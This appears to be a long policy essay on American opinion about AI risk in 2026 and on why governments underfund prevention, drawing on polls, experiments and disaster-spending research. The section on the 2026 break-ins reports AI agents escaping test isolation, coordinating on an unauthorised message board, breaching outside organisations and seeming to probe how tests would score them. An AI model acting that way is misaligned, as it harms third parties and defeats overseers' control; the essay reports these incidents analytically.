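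In an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres favoured the local Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. The researchers reported in Talking Points Memo (2026) that opposition was still linked to voting Democratic after they accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits, which makes it less likely that the link only reflects party loyalty. But people may adopt the views of a candidate they already like, so the link doesn't show which came first.

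Some Republicans also changed their position on data centres before the vote. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said his state would be the centre of AI development, but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium. Both candidates claimed they would restrict data centres, so the result wasn't simply a vote for or against them.

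Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

### Why people oppose data centres

The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they would oppose an AI data centre in their community rose from 65% in March 2026 to 72% in September. In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents about three possible reasons. Electricity costs were part of the reason for 72%, water use for 64% and noise for 41%. Distrust of AI was not one of the options, so the results don't show how many opponents were motivated by it.

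The August survey let people explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15%, distrust of AI or the AI industry in 13% and utility bills in 10%. The 13% may be a share of opponents only. If it is a share of everyone surveyed, about a fifth of opponents cited distrust. The people who cited distrust were not necessarily worried about extinction. One of them wanted AI to be better regulated and "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which could refer to almost any harm.

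People who give local reasons for opposing data centres may be motivated by a wider dislike of AI. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centres nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres stood for voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and for rising energy prices. His explanation is notable because a campaigner for AI safety has reason to cite fear of catastrophe instead.

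### What support for a slowdown says about money

None of the September questions asked people to accept higher taxes, higher prices or a stated loss of growth for safer AI. Quinnipiac came closest, finding that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Slower development has drawbacks, but people may not expect these to affect them personally.

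Suppose someone thinks slower AI would cost them $200 a year in lost pay and more expensive services. If they support a slowdown for the sake of safety, the added safety must be worth at least $200 a year to them. But someone who expects AI to take their job would gain from a slowdown, and could support one without caring about catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

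In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% wanted to slow or pause AI development, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Even if all of those pessimists wanted to slow or pause development, at least 24% of adults wanted to for some reason other than expecting AI to harm them on balance. Some of this group had no opinion about AI's effects, but others presumably expected to benefit and would still accept a delay. Their support is the best sign in these polls that people would give something up for safety, though the polls don't show how much.

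The choice between safety and staying ahead of other countries is also a real trade-off, and most people accepted it. But losing a national lead is different from paying out of their own pockets, and support could shrink once a policy had a price. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, suggested this about a basic income. Voters told her magazine's pollsters that they would support one if AI caused widespread problems, but she pointed out that the answer depends on whether it means $15,000 a person or $50,000.

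Coleman and colleagues did ask for an amount, and the median American answer was 11% of the world's income, far beyond any current budget. But they asked about extinction from every cause, and about the world's income rather than the respondent's own. People can more easily favour spending a large share of the world's income than paying more tax themselves.

The votes on data centres had real consequences, unlike answers to a poll. A town that rejects a data centre may give up jobs and tax revenue, and CBS polling earlier in 2026 found that more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than bad. Voters accepted that loss, but they expected to avoid noise, pressure on their water supply and higher electricity bills. They could have made the same choice without thinking about AI safety, and the company could still build in another state.

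## Do warnings, messages and accidents change what people support?

Polls measure how worried people are about AI, but a poll alone can't show what caused the worry. To find out, researchers have given some people a warning about AI, or a story that makes a distant risk feel closer, and compared them with people who read something else or nothing. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into the computers of several real organisations, which allows a rougher test of whether accidents change opinion.

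### Do warnings about extinction distract from other harms?

Critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. The essay *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A writer in *Undark* also questioned AI companies' motives, arguing that warning about a hypothetical threat costs them far less than dealing with the harm they cause now. That argument weakened in 2026, when some of those companies called for a slowdown that would cost them money.

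In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American. Some participants read five news headlines, with short summaries, that warned of existential risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in content.

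Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from those of the control group.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
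| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two effects in the top row and the 0.18 below them were statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 came close. It is the only sign in the table that extinction headlines distract people from other harms, and it did not recur three weeks later in a larger sample. So the headlines made people slightly more worried about extinction without making them consistently less worried about other harms. People still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

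The distraction objection is also about politics, where this experiment is less informative. Participants could rate every harm highly, but government officials have limited time, so working on extinction leaves them less for problems like biased hiring software. Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich. Testing the political version would require following bills, budgets and news coverage over several years.

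The experiment also measured beliefs, which may change without changing support for a policy. For example, YouGov's 2023 experiment with arguments for a pause found no clear effect on support.

### A lecture at Harvard

A longer argument might persuade people more than five headlines do. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard to about 180 people. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people whose surveys from before and after the event could be matched.

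The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers treated each answer as the middle of its range. The median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

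People who were new to the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show that experts react differently.

These results do not generalise to the public. People who attend a talk on why AI might kill everyone are unusual, and this audience already put the chance at 50% before Soares spoke, compared with the median of 15% that Rethink Priorities found among American adults. Respondents to the Harvard question were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates.

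Even for this audience, it isn't clear what caused the change. No comparison group heard a different talk, and some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness or social pressure, although the survey was anonymous. They answered straight after the event, so it isn't known whether the change lasted. Support had little room to grow, since 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

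### Making a risk feel personal

People might support prevention more if they could imagine the danger in their own lives. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that helps people write a story about themselves. Participants gave details about their circumstances, and the system wrote an opening in which an event disrupted their lives. They then continued the story while the system suggested phrases they could accept or ignore.

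These experiments covered two risks, a cut to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, neither of which was about AI. In the funding story, the cut left the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist doctor. The researchers compared the people who wrote these stories with people who read an expert's text on the same topic, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

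| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cyberattack (894 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness, compared with the expert's text | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with the expert's text | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

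A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 64th percentile. The stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but their effect on policy support was much less consistent. The effect on support for science funding was small when measured against the expert's text and could be due to chance when measured against unrelated writing.

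Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on attitudes to satellites, because the subject divides people less. They measured attitudes to science funding with two questions and attitudes to satellites with seven, so the two experiments are not fully comparable. In the science experiment, people who knew little about the subject became more supportive, but the stories had almost no effect on those who knew more.

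The expert's text on science funding was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. Participants who wrote about waiting for a doctor were thinking about a different event as well as about themselves, so the choice of event may explain part of the difference in closeness.

By late 2026, AI looked more like science funding than satellite security, because many Americans had already heard the warnings and opinion had begun to divide by party. Extinction is also hard to convey through a story about someone's future, because that person would be dead. A story about a rogue AI agent shutting down the local hospital might work better, but people could respond by wanting safer hospitals rather than policies to reduce AI risk.

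### Mobilisation or only concern?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs, relationships and mental health because warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public. They think people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain how people react to AI.

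Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative.

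Jobs scored highest, and children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health did poorly, largely because of one message about an AI therapist that had made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked mental health as best about as often as worst. These results support talking about jobs and children but give little reason to lead with mental health.

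People had to choose between messages, so they couldn't call every one compelling. But we can't tell from their choices how many people a message would mobilise. If a message about jobs would lead 200 people in 1,000 to sign a petition and one about extinction would lead 100, the scores could look the same as if the numbers were two and one. No one in the test had the chance to sign anything, so the researchers measured what people find persuasive and inferred what they would do.

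Most of the remaining data also measure worry. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Of those surveyed, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In focus groups, however, people rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a serious problem for the argument, because jobs was the highest-scoring theme.

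Internet searches are a little closer to behaviour, though people can look up a subject without doing anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, after staying near zero through earlier events such as the 2023 statement on extinction.

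The votes on data centres in November 2026 are stronger evidence that everyday harms can mobilise people, but opposing a data centre is different from supporting spending on AI safety.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of these agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision, in an environment it intended to be closed. Neither company knew about the attack at first, The Straits Times reports. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

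METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

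On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

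In these incidents, AI models did serious things that nobody had asked them to do, as many people who worry about losing control of AI had predicted. None was a catastrophe, but if accidents change opinion, these should have had some effect.

### Polls before and after

Few pollsters asked the same question on both sides of July 2026, and the best available comparisons give different answers.

| Pollster | Answer counted | Before | After |
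| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Existential Risk Observatory | AI named as a possible cause of extinction | 24% (December 2025) | 34% (August 2026) |
| YouGov, liberals | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| YouGov, conservatives | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

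The Quinnipiac University Poll said its result had changed little. If each poll had a margin of error of three points, the change between them would have a margin of about four, so a rise of more than two or three points is unlikely. But someone could find the break-ins alarming and still not expect AI to do them more harm in their daily life.

The Observatory asks about extinction itself, but it took its earlier poll seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, and its figure had already been growing quickly. Other polls also show that opinion of AI was getting worse before the break-ins. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which the share who thought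 AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. It came out on 29 July, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so most of the interviews probably took place before the disclosure.

The break-ins alone do not easily explain the YouGov figures in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Conservatives could read about the same accidents as liberals, yet only liberals had become more worried since 2023. People may have followed politicians they trust. President Trump called the warnings a hoax, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

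The small rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll between August and September can't settle the matter, since both polls were taken after the attack on Hugging Face. If the rise was more than chance, the AI companies' warnings are at least as likely to have caused it as the attack. Amodei published his essay on slowing down just over a week before the September poll ended, and 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. That month a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Another researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

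The timing of polls makes these causes harder to separate. Public First began interviewing people for Politico the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and found that 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of public warnings. Pollsters ask about AI when it is in the news, so they are likely to survey people when they are most worried.

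The warnings may have been partly a response to the break-ins. If so, the break-ins could have changed opinion through the warnings, even among people who never heard of Hugging Face. But a poll can't show whether the warnings would have happened anyway.

Some of what people feared matches what happened. The Pulse of NH reported that in ABC's October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than the 65% who saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. But there is no earlier reading to compare this with, and people already thought cyberattacks very likely when GovAI asked years before. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. That would be surprising if the break-ins had shaped their fears, because nobody had told those agents to attack.

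The polls don't show that the break-ins changed opinion, but a moderate effect on fear of catastrophe is still possible. A pollster could learn more by describing the Hugging Face attack to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone about spending on AI safety. That would show how people respond to the story without the surrounding news, at least among those who hadn't already heard it.

### Extinction or everyday harms?

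Campaigners who want to prevent a catastrophe disagree about whether to talk about it. Trippenbach and colleagues would start with everyday harms because more people care about them. In The News International's *New research reveals rising levels of AI anxiety across the US*, behavioural scientist Caroline Orr Bueno also says that most people are much more concerned about their pay and utility costs than about a hostile machine. Everyday harms may also hold attention longer, because layoffs and lawsuits over chatbots can give campaigners new examples each month, while a warning about extinction stays the same until it is too late to prevent it.

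Concern about everyday harms could also produce rules that help with larger ones. After a chatbot harms a child, a government might require companies to test models before release, hire independent auditors and protect whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that inspectors could use the same powers to look for catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as environmental policy. But they admit a campaign might stop at parental controls.

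Campaigners who lead with extinction can say they are being honest about their main concern. If voters learned that a campaign about jobs was really about extinction, they might stop trusting it. The policies people want also depend on what they fear. Someone worried about self-driving trucks may want a ban on them, and a parent may want age limits for chatbots, but neither policy would stop a company from building a model it can't control. Someone who fears that outcome has a reason to pay for research on control or support limits on the most powerful models.

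There is also some evidence that warnings about extinction reach people. Far more people in the Observatory's surveys now name AI as a possible cause of extinction, after several years of public warnings from scientists and company heads. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that campaigners can mention extinction without making people care less about other harms. People often worry about both anyway. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who feared losing his job, also brought up the killer robots of *Terminator*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

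Trippenbach and colleagues discuss one film about an enormous catastrophe that did affect the public. *The Day After*, shown on American television in 1983, depicted the effects of nuclear war. They think it worked because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. There had been no comparable event involving AI when they tested their messages in October 2025. The 2026 break-ins did far less damage than the bombing of a city, but campaigners can now use them as a real example of losing control of AI, so a message about them could be concrete and still address that risk.

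A campaign's effect on prevention spending depends more on which policies it produces than on how many people it reaches. Campaigns about everyday harms, such as those to jobs or children, seem to attract more attention, but they must then persuade their supporters to pay for preventing catastrophes. Researchers could test whether they can do this by showing people different messages and then letting them divide real money among retraining workers, protecting children online and research on controlling advanced AI.

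## Why do governments spend little on prevention even when voters are worried?

A campaign that convinced most voters of the risk would still have to persuade the government to spend money on it. Most Americans already tell pollsters that they want AI development to slow down, yet the federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of about $11 million a year. Governments also spend little on preventing damage from floods and hurricanes, even though nobody disputes that these disasters happen. Most of what political scientists know about the politics of prevention comes from decades of studying disaster budgets.

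### Relief wins votes

Between 1985 and 2004, the American federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether voters had encouraged this imbalance. They combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes in more than 3,000 counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004.

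For each county, they added up the relief and preparedness money that arrived in the three years before an election. They then compared the county with itself at other elections, allowing for the national swing, recent damage and the county's previous vote. Lasting differences between counties, such as hurricane-prone places leaning towards one party, therefore could not produce the result.

Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's county vote share, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The estimate was slightly below zero, and the upper end of its margin of error was a gain of only about 0.1 points for the same increase.

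Voters rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Money for clearing debris, which helps a whole community, won no votes. Nearly all preparedness spending also helps whole communities, so voters may have been rewarding money they received rather than choosing relief over prevention. Money spent in the last year before an election won about as many votes as money spread over three years, so voters were not simply forgetting earlier spending.

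This pattern is expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of damage. In their data, a 1% rise in this spending, or $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage over the following four-year term, or $49.4 million, which is $7.37 saved per dollar. Because flood defences last longer than four years, the $15 estimate also includes savings from later terms, with each term's savings valued about a third less than the previous term's to allow for interest and wear.

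Given statistical error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The $15 estimate is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund. If officials funded the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would save less than $15, though it could save much less and still be well worth spending.

### Prevention that nobody hears about

For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. They found that 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about Covid, gave similar results. The paper disputes Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that voters care only about relief after a disaster.

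They also asked people to judge an imaginary governor running for re-election. Some versions of the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, and others had left spending unchanged. The share who would definitely vote for the governor was 9.9 percentage points higher with extra spending on prevention, but only 1.5 points higher with extra spending on relief, funded in the same way.

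The samples were not random, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting an imaginary governor, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters passed nine of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, and some took place just after a disaster. But voters who didn't care about preparedness probably wouldn't have approved measures costing up to $6 billion. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more.

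Both sets of findings could be right. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent, and a referendum puts the plan on the ballot paper. In an ordinary election, voters have to find out for themselves. A family that gets a cheque after a hurricane knows about it, but few people could say what the government spends on drainage in their county, and nobody sees the damage that a levee prevents.

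Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than about preparation, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise a prevention programme, so voters never learn about it and can't reward the politician for it.

Project Impact, an American programme in the late 1990s, tried to make prevention visible. It gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in deciding how to spend the money. Healy and Malhotra report that between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in these counties than in others. The government had chosen the communities, so they may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote. The next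 administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that it reportedly helped limit the damage from an earthquake near Seattle.

Efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe are even harder to see than efforts to prevent a flood. People can see a flood wall, but if government testers persuaded a company to hold back a dangerous model, the public might hear only that a product was late.

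### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Governments might still neglect prevention even if voters were better informed. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational and know that politicians spend too little on prevention. These voters still re-elect most incumbents, and would punish one who spent more, because they do not know politicians' motives.

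A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all politicians are honest and the other half want to steer contracts to their friends. The dishonest ones always propose an expensive levee, while the honest ones propose it only when engineers say the town needs it, which happens 30% of the time. Out of 100 politicians, 50 dishonest and 15 honest ones would propose the levee, so a voter who hears the proposal should think there is a 77% chance that the politician is dishonest.

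It is reasonable for voters to reject a politician who proposes a levee, even though the town sometimes needs one. Honest politicians who expect this reaction won't propose levees, which makes voters even more suspicious of anyone who does. Relief spending arouses less suspicion because everyone can see the flooded houses.

The example would not work if voters could read the engineers' report and trusted it. It is also unclear how many voters think this way. When Gilens and colleagues offered the danger of corruption as a reason to prefer relief, respondents rated it only fair to good and found several other reasons more convincing. But a person can reject a general argument about corruption and still suspect a particular politician.

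Voters may suspect that measures meant to make AI safer also serve the interests of AI companies. Most voters cannot judge whether a laboratory needs another $100 million for testing, and many of the experts work for companies that could profit from the decision. Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow may make AI safer, protect those companies from competition, or do both.

### Doubting that the government will deliver

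Voters may think a policy is a good idea and still doubt that later governments will carry it out. In *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), Jacobs and Matthews tested whether such doubts explain why people undervalue distant benefits. They gave 1,067 American adults a short description of a reform to Social Security, the public pension system. Starting immediately, workers would pay slightly more and pensioners would receive slightly less, to avoid larger tax rises and benefit cuts later. Some people read that the trouble would start in 5 years, others in 10 or 40.

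Support, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.10 lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was five years away. This moderate effect was about as large as the difference associated with having a college degree. People who trusted the government to use money wisely showed no detectable preference for early benefits, while people with little trust were very sensitive to the delay.

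The researchers did not assign trust at random, so something else about trusting people could explain the difference. To create confidence, they told some people that experts agreed the reform would work, but this raised the perceived chance of success by only 0.04 on the same kind of scale. Expert agreement may do little to reassure people who doubt the politicians rather than the plan.

The published version of the study, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), identifies two doubts, whether the policy would have the promised effect and whether politicians would keep their commitments. It finds little evidence that impatience mattered. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, an experiment on policies whose benefits arrive several elections later, also reports only a slight preference for quicker rewards. If doubt is the main obstacle, a policy's design should affect support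 for it. In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), Jacobs and Matthews argue that support for public investment depends on whether institutions make the promised benefits credible.

AI safety has a credibility problem in the United States. A new administration can rename an agency, change its purpose or cut its budget, and the federal AI centre's tasks already include promoting innovation. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately, and two-thirds said it probably or certainly would not. Most Democrats and independents were sceptical, while Republicans were divided.

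The CBS question covered every use of AI, so it does not measure what people think about preventing a catastrophe. People can also support a policy they expect to fail, and most Americans want independent safety standards for AI companies. Still, someone who expects the government to fail has a good reason to refuse it more tax money, and might prefer rules that companies have to pay for.

### Paying for other countries' safety

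If one country pays to make AI safer, it also protects countries that paid nothing. Economists call this kind of safety a global public good. Each country is tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying the safety while leaving others to pay for it.

Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and reduces the world's expected loss from AI by $100 billion. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if the harm would fall equally on everyone, Americans would receive about $4 billion of the benefit. The world would gain ten times what the programme costs, but a government that counted only benefits to Americans would turn it down. If every country paid in proportion to its population, the American share would be about $400 million, but the United States would save even that if other countries funded the programme without it.

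The temptation to free-ride disappears if the benefit is large enough. The United States receives 4% of the benefit, so it gains from paying for the whole programme if the worldwide benefit is more than 25 times the cost. Many people who worry about AI think that safety research easily passes this test. If they are right, free-riding cannot explain why the United States spends so little. If free-riding were the explanation, smaller countries should also contribute least, since they receive a smaller share of the benefit. But Britain, with about a fifth of America's population, gives its AI institute roughly eight times as much money as America gives its own.

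Slowing down AI development is harder than paying for research, because a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. Suppose slowing down costs a country 10 in lost output and makes both countries safer, a benefit worth 15 to each. If only one slows down, it also loses a lead worth 20, which the other gains. The table shows the result for one country.

| | The rival slows down | The rival carries on |
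| --- | --- | --- |
| The country slows down | 20 | −15 |
| The country carries on | 35 | 0 |

The country does better by carrying on, whether or not its rival slows down. The rival has the same choice, so both carry on and get 0, though each would get 20 if both slowed down. If the lead were worth less than 5, however, each country would gain by slowing down even if the other did not.

American arguments about China are partly about how much a lead in AI is worth. People who expect AI to decide which country dominates the world value the lead very highly, but those who expect advanced AI to escape anyone's control think it is worth little, because the winner would be destroyed too. If both governments expected AI to escape control, they could slow down without trusting each other.

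Voters seem less worried about the AI race with China than many politicians are, since large majorities tell pollsters that safety should come before staying ahead. But politicians still have a reason to avoid an American slowdown, because voters would know whom to blame if China then took the lead, and nobody could prove it if the slowdown prevented a catastrophe.

### Organised money

Suppose a safety rule would cost four AI companies $1 billion each and give Americans benefits worth $5 billion in total. The country would gain overall, but each person would get only about $15. Few people would write to Congress over $15, while each company could spend millions fighting the rule and still save money if it defeated the rule. The imbalance is greater for a rule that protects future generations, who cannot lobby or vote.

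The AI industry put large sums into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that could raise and spend unlimited amounts, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It wanted a single national AI policy instead of different state laws. Meta set up its own groups to spend on state elections.

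In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards (and is separate from the pollster Public First). This was much less than the group's opponents started with. Because the industry was divided, lobbying is harder to treat as a simple contest between companies and the public.

Groups that favour faster AI development gained little from their spending in the November elections, but the results may understate their influence. A legislator who fears a multimillion-dollar campaign may never propose a strict bill, and lobbyists can weaken the details of a law long after voters have stopped following it.

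Lobbying explains weak rules better than it explains small research budgets. An AI company has an obvious reason to oppose limits on the models it can build, but much less reason to oppose $100 million of public money for studying how to control them, and it might welcome the funding. Companies could still object if they expected the research to lead to stricter rules.

### Spending after the emergency

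Public health officials often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an epidemic and lose interest afterwards. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American government gave state and local health departments about $940 million a year to prepare for emergencies. By 2019 the main grant had fallen to about $675 million, before allowing for inflation. In late 2014 Congress approved about $5.4 billion to fight Ebola. The Obama administration took more than $500 million from what remained of that fund less than two years later, to fight the Zika virus while Congress argued over new money.

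The cycle continued despite Covid. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over the following decade to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never provided most of the money.

The US government kept planning between epidemics. Glock (2022) lists several of its strategies from before Covid, including one drawn up with Canada and Mexico and another that Congress had demanded. Congress also passed a pandemic preparedness law in 2019, months before the outbreak. Politicians can show concern by producing a plan, which costs little, whereas keeping factories and stockpiles ready costs money every year.

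Some of what governments create during a panic usually survives the neglect that follows. The federal agency that develops vaccines and drugs for emergencies was created in 2006, after a scare over bird flu, and it helped pay for Covid vaccines 14 years later. Each emergency may therefore leave people better protected than before, even if much of the funding doesn't last.

Interest in flood defences fades in a similar way. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern. These figures exaggerate the decline, because the second question allowed one answer instead of two and engineers had repaired some of the damage by then. Governments had lost interest before, too. After a hurricane hit the city in 1965, the federal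 government began improving its levees and planned to finish by 1978, but the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

AI may be entering such a cycle. Britain announced extra money for its AI institute three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the pattern holds, the most important question is which lasting institutions the government sets up before attention fades.

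The cycle depends on emergencies that people survive. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies neglect the rarest catastrophes most because they cannot learn from experience of them. The name refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. CSER's summary of his lecture, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, explains that societies can learn from such losses and organise to prevent them. Nobody could learn from extinction afterwards, and no voters or courts would be left to punish whoever caused it.

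Wiener thinks this inability to learn is the best argument for acting in advance, a stronger one than uncertainty about the risk. But he warns that badly chosen precautions could create new catastrophic risks. One example might be an AI slowdown that let a less careful country take the lead.

Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, but in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, voters rated AI's dangers higher than experts did. His account of politics without experience may still apply to AI, but a lack of public worry explains low spending on preventing AI catastrophes less well than it does for other rare catastrophes.

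### Asteroids and the ozone layer

Governments sometimes do pay for protection before a disaster happens. In 1998 NASA agreed to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached the goal only slightly late. No such asteroid had hit the Earth in recorded history. The United States paid for most of the work, although the benefits were global.

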